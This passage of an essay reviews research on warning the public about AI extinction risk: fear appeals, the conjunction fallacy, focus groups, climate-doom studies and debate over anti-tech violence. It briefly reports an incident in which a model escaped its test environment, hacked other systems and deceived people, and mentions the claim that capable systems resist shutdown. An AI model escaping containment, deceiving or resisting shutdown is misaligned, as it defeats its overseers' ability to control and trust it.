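A warning about AI has less of this advantage. The greenhouse effect is established physics, whereas the claim that capable systems will resist being switched off is partly a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Critics also have their own mechanisms, such as the one Kestin raised at Harvard about language models learning from human writing. So explaining the mechanism may start an argument about AI instead of settling one. That may be good enough for a speaker who wants listeners to be receptive, because they can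 then dispute a specific step and not just a frightening conclusion.

### Asking people to explain it themselves

A speaker could also ask the audience to describe the mechanism themselves. Someone who is sure that engineers will keep AI under control might become less sure after trying to explain how.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested this idea on political policies in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). People who tried to explain in detail how a policy worked realised they understood it less well than they had thought, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have this effect. The result became popular as a remedy for political division, and Ranney and Clark cite it as evidence that explaining mechanisms reduces polarisation.

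Other researchers have failed to reproduce the main result. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become less extreme. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the work, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed attempt, from 2023.

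Asking "How would you switch off a system that doesn't want you to?" may therefore make listeners notice a gap in their knowledge without changing their view of AI. These failures provide little evidence about the mechanism warning, because there the speaker does the explaining. Moderating people's views is also an odd goal for someone who wants them to worry more.

### When detail makes a story too believable

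Detail can mislead an audience when speakers explain how AI might kill people, and they are often tempted to tell a full story with a company, a laboratory accident and a date. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates, although any flood it described would also count as a flood in North America.

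This is called the conjunction fallacy. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last term cannot be more than 1, adding B can never make the whole more likely than A alone. The extra detail makes the story easier to imagine, and people take that as a sign that it is likely.

A poll about AI shows a similar pattern. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56 percent were concerned when the question specified losing the job because of AI. AI is only one possible cause of job loss, but naming it seems to have made the danger easier to picture. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, because the question was about concern rather than probability.

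Long scenarios are especially likely to seem more probable than they are. Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps, and each is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, but a reader who finds each step believable may well think the story is more likely than not.

People can still be right to worry more after hearing a scenario. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe was impossible because they couldn't imagine how one would happen has learned something if the scenario is plausible. But they would be wrong to think that this particular story is more likely than catastrophe in general. A general mechanism is safer in this respect. For example, the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on applies to many stories, so refuting one of them doesn't refute the claim. Speakers who tell a detailed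 story can say that it is one example among many.

### Stories against statistics

Stories about real events avoid the conjunction fallacy because the events have already happened. They also seem persuasive. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis of research on environmental messages, found that narrative evidence raised both perceived risk and intentions to act. The effect of statistical evidence depended more on the circumstances.

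This finding supports opening with an incident rather than a figure such as p(doom). But it comes from research on environmental messages, and a story about a polluted river is easier to relate to than one about an AI system in a data centre.

A true story can also mislead people about how common something is. People tend to judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so one well-told account of a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide may make such deaths seem common, whether or not they are. A speaker can correct for this by saying how often such things happen, if anyone knows. For incidents in which AI systems escape control, there is often no good count, and a speaker can honestly admit that.

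### Leading with jobs and children

The strongest published argument for opening with present harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, which has surveyed the public in five countries about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement, and that campaigns should instead lead with AI's effects on jobs and children.

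They give three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor opening:

- people avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message;
- people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic;
- people engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are applying findings from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these findings hold for AI. The second reason also conflicts somewhat with the conjunction fallacy. A detailed scenario might feel more likely because it is vivid, or less likely because events in it move too fast. They did not test which.

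One exception to their argument is the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they agree changed opinion about nuclear war. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and to millions having lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this is right, a warning about catastrophe can work when the audience knows of a precedent. That supports telling people about a real AI incident at least as much as it supports changing the topic to jobs.

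Their other evidence concerns what people already care about. In the five-country survey, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and an international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't predict lasting involvement.

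To test the idea more directly, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition. On average, a participant saw each message about three times.

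Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often picked as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can change the average a lot. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that removing it raised the theme's average to about zero. That message told a small story, so stories don't always do better than plain statements. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk directly did better than those that told a vivid story or appealed to what most people think.

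### What last place means

The study used maximum difference scaling, which is good at finding out which messages people prefer. People have to choose between messages, so they can't rate every message highly. But the method compares messages only with each other, not with hearing no message.

Suppose 100 people each pick the best and worst of the same four messages. A message's score is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst. Suppose also that people in two towns rank the messages identically. In each town, researchers show each message to a separate group and count how many people sign a petition. Another group sees no message.

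| Message | Best | Worst | Score | Signed in town A | Signed in town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 | 16% | 12% |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | 15% | 11% |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 | 14% | 10% |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 | 13% | 6% |
| No message | | | | 10% | 10% |

The extinction message raises the share of people who sign from 10 percent to 13 in town A and lowers it in town B. It scores −40 in both, so a researcher who has only the scores can't tell the towns apart. The scores always add up to zero, so some messages will score below zero even if all of them are excellent.

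Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their results show that people find it less compelling than jobs or children, which is useful to a campaigner who has time for only one topic, but not that it has no effect or puts people off. Participants were also choosing what they thought would move them, which people don't always predict well. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about the risk to jobs but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

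One experiment suggests that warnings about extinction have some effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and showed a control group none. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

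Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so both research teams agree that people find immediate harms more believable. But if reminders of death made most people dismiss the message, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, the headlines should not have raised belief.

The Harvard audience also heard about extinction from the start, and Kestin and Soares report that the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. But Soares also explained why he expects the worst case, so the event is evidence only for presenting the worst case together with a mechanism.

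### After a real incident

The most direct evidence about incidents comes from two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they react to each part of a script. Each round had separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the researchers had expected to win people's trust by starting with present concerns and then moving on to catastrophic risks. In the first round, they argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

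For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect. People on both sides stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

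Conservatives' doubts about the executives probably don't mean they worry less about AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2 percent of Republicans, 85.2 percent of Democrats and 86.8 percent of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. The conservatives in the focus groups may have trusted these three men less, or suspected them of selling something. The credibility of a warning about a real incident depends less on the audience's opinion of the speaker, because other people can check what happened.

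The two rounds are weak evidence about how large the effect was. Engagious gives no number of participants and no scores, and focus groups are usually small. The incident was also not the only thing that changed:

- the second script openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood;
- it replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber, which had done badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which did better;
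- the second round took place weeks later, when the incident had become better known.

Acknowledging the resemblance to science fiction could have helped by itself, because the script then answered that objection with a real event. Participants named films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* in response. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like entertainment, but in these groups the films seem to have given people a familiar way to think about it.

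Still, the result bears on hostility as well as belief. A listener who calls a warning fearmongering is accusing the speaker of trying to manipulate people, which is close to what reactance questionnaires measure. The conservative groups made that complaint less after hearing about a real event, even though they still heard the warning about the future. Researchers could test whether the incident was responsible by randomly assigning people to hear the same script with the executives, with the incident, or with neither.

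A speaker who relies on an incident has to describe its scale accurately. A system that escapes a test environment shows that escape is possible, but not that people will be unable to stop a more capable system. If the audience later learns that the speaker exaggerated, it may doubt the rest of the warning.

### Do nearer harms lead people to the larger one?

People who recommend opening with harm to jobs or children may expect an audience that worries about these harms to start worrying about extinction too. Or they may want the audience to support laws that would also reduce the risk of extinction, even if it never worries about that risk.

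Trippenbach and colleagues mean mainly the second. They think anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help against larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They caution that this won't happen automatically, since governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which could calm the public without giving anyone the power to check a dangerous new system.

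There is little evidence that worry about one kind of harm spreads to the other. Hoes and Gilardi found in people's answers that concern about existential risks was distinct from concern about immediate risks, so a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. In Engagious' first round, starting with present concerns was not enough to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, who also needed to hear about the incident.

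The PauseAI campaigner who failed to recruit artists had been thinking of people who become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals. But people can only take up a movement's other concerns this way if they join it.

Blue Rose Research's polling suggests that when a campaign is about jobs, people may ask the government to protect workers. Seventy-nine percent of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Fifty-eight percent wanted the government to put helping those workers first, while 20 percent preferred incentives for companies to innovate. A campaign video the firm gives as an example claims that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing at the expense of the companies and billionaires who profit from AI.

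Nothing in that plan would slow AI development, and its funding would depend on AI being profitable. The firm measured how much such videos increased support for Democrats, not how worried they made people about AI. Someone who wants to prevent extinction but gives a warning like this is warning about a different, smaller danger. They would also be open to Soares's objection that people who soften the content of a warning misrepresent what they fear. Neither problem applies to someone who mainly fears unemployment.

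A campaigner who wants only specific safety measures may not need to convince anyone about extinction. Engagious' participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures.

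A halt to AI development is much harder to justify by present harms alone. People who worry about children and chatbots can reasonably ask for safer chatbots, and people who worry about wages can ask for a share of the profits. A halt makes most sense to someone who believes the larger danger is real, so its supporters eventually have to talk about that danger.

People who warn about AI may find the public more receptive than they expect. In Blue Rose Research's polling, 69 percent of respondents thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, but the question didn't specify the harm, and AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues by importance.

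PauseAI has tried combining a current, easily checked incident with the worst case. When it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, its signs, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care. Nobody seems to have measured whether passers-by came away thinking about the broken commitments or about extinction.

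## Does talk of catastrophe cause hostility, despair or action?

People who advise against talking about extinction often say that frightening messages backfire because the audience gets angry with the speaker or gives up hope, and either way does nothing. This belief comes partly from an experiment about brushing teeth.

### Three lectures on dental hygiene

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach tested the effect of fear on high-school students. According to *Attitude and Opinion Change*, a summary from the time, they wrote a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene in three forms. All three gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice, but differed in the strength of their fear appeal, the attempt to persuade an audience by describing a threat to it.

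Janis and Feshbach found that their mildest lecture changed attitudes more than their most frightening one, and that the change held up better afterwards (Simpson, 2017, *Appeal to fear in health care*). They described three ways anxious people defend themselves: not paying attention, becoming hostile to the speaker and rejecting the arguments, or avoiding the topic by forgetting it or playing down the danger. The second is close to what researchers now call reactance.

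Later experiments gave mixed results. Boster and Mongeau's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* describes some in which people followed the advice more closely after a frightening message and others in which they followed it less. Chu's *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency* (1966) suggests a reason for the difference. Chu warned 1,204 schoolchildren about roundworms and counted how many wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted it when the talk made infection sound worse or more likely, or when it described the drug as more effective.

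### Witte's model

Kim Witte built this idea into a theory of why fear appeals sometimes fail, which Witte (1992) set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter, calls it the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today. Its full name is the extended parallel process model, and it works in four steps:

1. The reader judges the threat: how bad would it be, and could it happen to me? If the answer to either is reassuring, the reader loses interest and the message does nothing.
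2. If the threat seems serious, the reader becomes frightened and judges efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that one can help do it.
3. If efficacy seems high, the reader thinks about the danger and follows the advice. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If efficacy seems low, the reader gets rid of the fear instead, by denying the danger, refusing to think about it or deciding that the speaker is manipulative. Witte calls this fear control.

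The blunt warning in the first section, that people will lose control of AI systems and a great many will die, contains a threat but no remedy. On this theory, someone who believes it will probably end up at step 4. Suppose the speaker adds, "Your senator votes on Tuesday on a bill to stop this, and the last one failed by two votes." The danger is as great as before, but the listener now has something to do and a reason to think it could work.

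The model also suggests that hedging is a poor way to reduce defensiveness. Changing "will" to "may" makes the threat look smaller, which could calm readers, but it gives those who are still frightened nothing to do.

### What happened in 248 samples

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score for each sample. The average effect was d = 0.29 in the direction the message recommended. By the formula in the first section, about 58 percent of the time someone who saw the frightening message would be closer to its advice than someone who didn't.

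| Fear appeals | Samples | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 |
| Asking for something once, such as a vaccination | 82 | 0.43 |
| Asking for something repeatedly, such as exercise | 166 | 0.21 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |

These figures support half of Witte's theory. Messages did about twice as well when they told people that the advice worked or that they could follow it. But messages without such a statement also worked on average, whereas the theory predicts denial. In the experiment by Wong and Cappella, one of the larger ones in the collection, the threat had an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy (278 people) and −0.01 with low efficacy (277 people). Even in that experiment, the threat with low efficacy had almost no effect rather than backfiring.

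As Tannenbaum and colleagues note, the gap between the two kinds of message comes mostly from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderately frightening one (d = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Making an already frightening message more frightening may therefore gain nothing, though the interval is wide enough that a moderate gain or loss is possible.

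Mentioning death didn't make messages ineffective either. Some psychologists expect reminders of death to make people defensive, which is one reason the Seismic Foundation gives for not opening with extinction. In 89 of the 248 samples, people had read a message that used the word "death", and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the predictions they tested about it. The one negative average, −0.11, came from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. That is too close to zero to count as a backfire. If the effect is real, it may matter for warnings that tell AI engineers the work they are proud of could kill people.

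Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average. In some of the individual samples they analyzed, however, frightened people did the opposite of what the message advised, and the results varied far more than chance would explain.

Simpson objects that the meta-analysis merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and didn't report behaviour separately. The second complaint seems mistaken, because Tannenbaum and colleagues put separate analyses in an appendix. Simpson's stronger objection is that comparing a frightening message with a mild one, or with no message, shows only that more fear works better than less. It can't show that fear works better than a different approach, such as teaching people how to do what the message asks.

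Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks they trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, and another that thinks they generally work. There is often little evidence of how people then behave. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour. That study compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found the same vaccination rates.

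A bigger gap for campaigners who worry about hostility is that anger at the speaker was not among the meta-analysis's outcomes. A fear appeal "backfires" in this analysis if people move away from its advice, so someone who resents an anti-smoking film and then quits smoking would count as a success. Only 71 of the samples included any measure of how frightened people felt.

### A danger that nobody can avoid alone

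Most of these messages were about health and safety, and a warning about AI differs from them in ways that could weaken the effect.

A person who is afraid of tetanus can get vaccinated and be protected. A person who is afraid of AI can write to a representative, who may ignore the letter, vote for a law that fails, or help pass one that other countries don't copy. Each of these doubts lowers perceived efficacy. An honest speaker can't remove them all, since one person's letter rarely decides anything. The speaker can only show that pressure from many people has worked before or is close to working now.

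People also disagree about whether the danger is real. Few people doubt that tooth decay is real, so someone who rejects a dental lecture is probably being defensive. Someone who rejects a warning about extinction may instead have considered the threat and found it unconvincing, which ends the process at the first step of Witte's model. Adding a remedy won't persuade that person, who needs better reasons to believe in the danger.

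Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that fear appeals from self-interested groups, such as companies, are less effective than those from benevolent ones, but the studies they collected seldom described the source well enough to test this.

Very few experiments have compared a threat to oneself with a threat to everyone. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, the effect on attitudes was −0.52 when the message threatened the listener, 0.84 when it threatened the listener's family and 0.01 when it threatened the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, so this is very weak evidence.

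Warnings about AI may meet less resistance than health warnings, which often ask people to stop doing something they enjoy. Smokers, for example, have a motive to find fault with a message about lung cancer. Most people would lose nothing noticeable if a government stopped companies from training larger AI systems, so they have less motive to find fault with the warning.

### Climate doom

Climate change is a better comparison because it is also a collective danger that some people doubt. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published a well-known case against frightening climate messages. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either disastrous consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after the disastrous ending and less sceptical after the hopeful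 one. In a second experiment with 45 volunteers, those the researchers had led to think about justice were more sceptical after a frightening video.

Feinberg and Willer argued that a catastrophe that kills innocent children contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the catastrophe. But their samples were small, and their first experiment compared a message about disaster with one about solutions, so readers of the hopeful message also learned that something could be done. That experiment doesn't show that a frightening message is worse than no message.

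Willer later took part in a far larger test. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary text. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions, and its effect varied with the outcome measured.

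| Outcome | Effect of the doom messages |
|---|---|
| Willingness to share a climate fact on social media | Rose by 12.1 percent, the most of any intervention |
| Support for climate policies | Fell among people who had doubted or were unsure about climate change |
| Trees planted by doing a tedious task online | Fell |

The messages did very well on sharing, but they were less useful for getting laws passed because they put off the people who still needed persuading.

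The loss of support among doubters is a little less certain than it sounds, because Vlasceanu and colleagues didn't ask people in the intervention groups what they had believed beforehand and instead estimated it with a statistical model. Doubters were also a minority, and belief in climate change averaged 85.7 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Fatigue probably contributed to the drop in tree planting, because the interventions that reduced it were also the longest and the trees came last in the survey. However, some of the reductions remained when the researchers allowed for time. The researchers mention learned helplessness as another possibility, since people may have felt that a few trees were pointless against such a large problem. But writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future also reduced planting, as did an appeal to work together, and neither of those is gloomy.

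#### Training people to spot doom

Doom messages may also look manipulative. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) tested whether a short video could teach people to notice the manipulation. Psychological inoculation warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them weak examples of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. The video explained how headlines play on emotions, with examples such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". A control group watched a video about drawing.

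All 521 participants, who lived in the United Kingdom, then scrolled through a simulated social media feed and rated climate headlines from 1 (not manipulative at all) to 7 (very manipulative).

| Headlines | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard climate headlines | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Doom headlines | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Gap between the two | 1.09 | 2.01 |

The reported effect of d = 0.68 is the difference between the gaps in the last row. It measures how much the training helped people tell doom headlines from ordinary climate news, not how much harm doom headlines do. The control group's ratings are more useful to anyone who writes warnings. Even without training, people rated the doom headlines about one point more manipulative than ordinary climate news.

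Political leaning affected ratings nearly as much as tone did. In the control group, right-leaning participants found standard climate headlines about as manipulative (4.00) as left-leaning participants found doom headlines (3.99). A more moderate tone would therefore not have completely won over right-leaning readers.

People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived manipulation. O'Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign that doom messages may undermine action. But people who care little about the climate would probably have weak intentions and find the headlines manipulative even if the headlines didn't change their intentions.

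The experiment gives some reason to prefer that second explanation. The training raised perceived manipulation by 0.94 points. If perceived manipulation weakened intentions at the rate above, the trained group's intentions should have been about 0.12 points lower. They were 0.04 points higher (3.32 against 3.28), which would be unlikely if the true effect were a drop of 0.12. But the training might have strengthened intentions in some other way that cancelled the loss. Because everyone saw both kinds of headline, the experiment can't show the effect of seeing doom headlines compared with seeing none.

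The trained group also disliked and flagged doom posts more often and shared them less. This should concern people who warn about AI, because a video that presents "extinction" as a manipulative word could make even true warnings look dishonest. Companies could make such videos as easily as universities.

Earlier work that O'Boyle and colleagues cite provides better evidence of reactance. In that work, overemphasising the threat of climate change increased reactance among Republicans and reduced their intentions to act. This agrees with the 63-country test, where the doom messages put off sceptics.

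#### Anger at the danger

People who get angry when they read a warning may still want to act on it. In *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act* (von Gal, Fabiani and Piccardi, 2024), Italian volunteers read one of three texts, about archaeology, the causes of climate change, or both its causes and future consequences. The third text frightened people most and did the most to make them want to act. Those who read it and were angrier about the consequences had stronger intentions to sign a petition or vote for a party that fights the climate crisis. Fear did not predict intentions in that group.

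The questionnaire asked about anger at what climate change would do, not anger at the message. Asking only "How angry do you feel?" could lead researchers to mistake a campaign's most promising supporters for opponents. The sample was small, though. The researchers excluded more than half of their 265 volunteers, for reasons such as implausibly fast reading, which left only 33 people in the group that read about consequences.

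### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI warnings worry less about frightening people than about drawing attention away from current harms. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. If talk of doomsday used up the public's concern, campaigners against extinction would be harming people who already suffer from biased or careless uses of AI.

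Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments mainly to test this. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read headlines about catastrophe, which raised belief in catastrophic risk. Two other groups read headlines about present harms or about benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

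The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed people's ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation, compared with reading nothing. The asterisk marks the only difference that was still significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
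| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe did not appear to distract people from AI's ordinary harms. If anything, it made them slightly more inclined to think AI capable of such harms. Five of the six estimated effects were positive. The one negative effect, in May, narrowly missed significance, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it.

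This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have a fixed capacity to worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which do have limited space and time. A minister who spends a year on a treaty about extinction may neglect chatbots even if voters care about both. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of years of coverage.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings, so we can't tell from it whether the headlines led to action. It doesn't report anger either. Brodeur and colleagues' texts about AI's environmental benefits and risks shifted opinion as intended, with no sign of a backfire, but those risks were much less severe than extinction. The Harvard survey covered extinction but not anger or plans to act.

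### Why people reject the 2023 statement

Researchers can also ask people what puts them off. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up, 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations into themes. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports how common each theme was as a percentage of the people who disagreed. One answer could fit several themes.

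| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Little of the response was hostile. A few people mocked the idea ("I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies"), and one objected to the "fearful/pessimistic approach", but the most common response was to calmly compare AI with other risks. Many thought it was unfair or exaggerated for the statement to compare AI to nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which is not in the statement. Younger people made such comparisons more often than older people (43.3 percent against 27.8 percent).

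The comparison with nuclear war may therefore have reduced support for the statement. Someone who said that AI is "not nuclear war bad" may still have thought it dangerous, and might support a law to make it safer. Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparison could provoke a backlash, but notes that without it people might take "risk" to mean something like lost jobs.

The "not yet" objection calls for a different reply. Many respondents seemed to think that nobody needs to prepare if today's AI can't cause extinction. A speaker could explain, without predicting a date, why preparation has to start early. This objection has also probably weakened the most since the respondents wrote in 2023, when one reasoned that the danger must be distant because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

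Hardly any of these answers would change if the speaker replaced "will" with "may". The statement already uses the word "risk", and people's objections were about how AI compares with other dangers, whether it could kill everyone, and when. Speakers might be able to answer those objections with an argument, but not by hedging.

Some respondents who said "not yet" or "we'll control it" may have been frightened and trying to calm themselves, as a supporter of Witte's model could argue. But people who have thought about the matter and aren't frightened say the same things, and nobody measured the respondents' fear. Without that measurement, supporters of the model can explain any disagreement as denial, which makes it too easy to dismiss critics.

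### Does apocalyptic talk lead to violence?

In 2026 a more serious accusation became common, that warnings about extinction encourage people to attack those who build AI. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three days after someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre. An earlier case involved the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths.

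Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Islamic State and some white supremacist groups have used a coming apocalypse to justify killing. The man police arrested for the attack on Altman's home had told podcast reporters beforehand that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race" and written a list of AI executives to kill. Abrams concludes that the industry's leaders should be open about risks but avoid "doomerism".

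The link between belief and violence is plausible in the Altman case, where the suspect explained his reasons, but weaker in Indianapolis. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports that the gunman left a note reading "No Data Centers", a complaint about local construction that doesn't mention extinction. The article blames wider anger over jobs, prices and electricity bills, and executives who keep predicting either mass unemployment or the end of humanity. When the article was published, police had not arrested anyone for the shooting.

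Nobody has tested whether apocalyptic language causes such attacks, and the comparison with religious extremists is only an analogy. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so the belief alone doesn't explain why a few do. Violent people may also look for a cause that seems to excuse them, in which case they would have found another.

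None of this rules out a very small effect, which could still matter. If a blunt warning led one extra person in 50 million to attempt an attack, a post that reached 100 million people would lead to two extra attempts. An experiment with 10,000 participants would be far too small to detect this effect.

But softer wording might not help. The suspect hedged when he told the podcast that AI would "likely" end the human race. A person prepared to kill over a likely extinction might also kill over the 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, whom Abrams quotes approvingly for urging a sober tone. Speakers would have to stop mentioning the danger to remove the motive, and Abrams doesn't ask for that.

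Silence can also do harm, because if the danger is real, people who never hear about it can't vote, protest or press for safety laws. *Big bang, low bar* argues from the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so even a person who thinks extinction from AI improbable has reason to want it discussed. The violence has to be weighed against the harm of silence, but if the warnings are right, extinction would be far worse than the violence.

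Abrams' complaint applies more to company executives than to campaigners. Executives say their product could end civilisation, yet they keep building it. Abrams thinks such statements should come with careful development, which competition between the companies prevents. A listener who believes the executives and sees no one acting on the warning could easily conclude that lawful means have failed, and gentler language would not change that inaction.

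Campaigners can give frightened people lawful ways to act and condemn violence in the same speech, which executives rarely do. Under Witte's model, this should turn fear towards petitions and letters, because it gives people the sense, missing from a bare warning, that they can do something effective. But researchers developed the model to explain why people floss or quit smoking, and nobody knows whether it applies to the rare person who is considering a firebomb attack.
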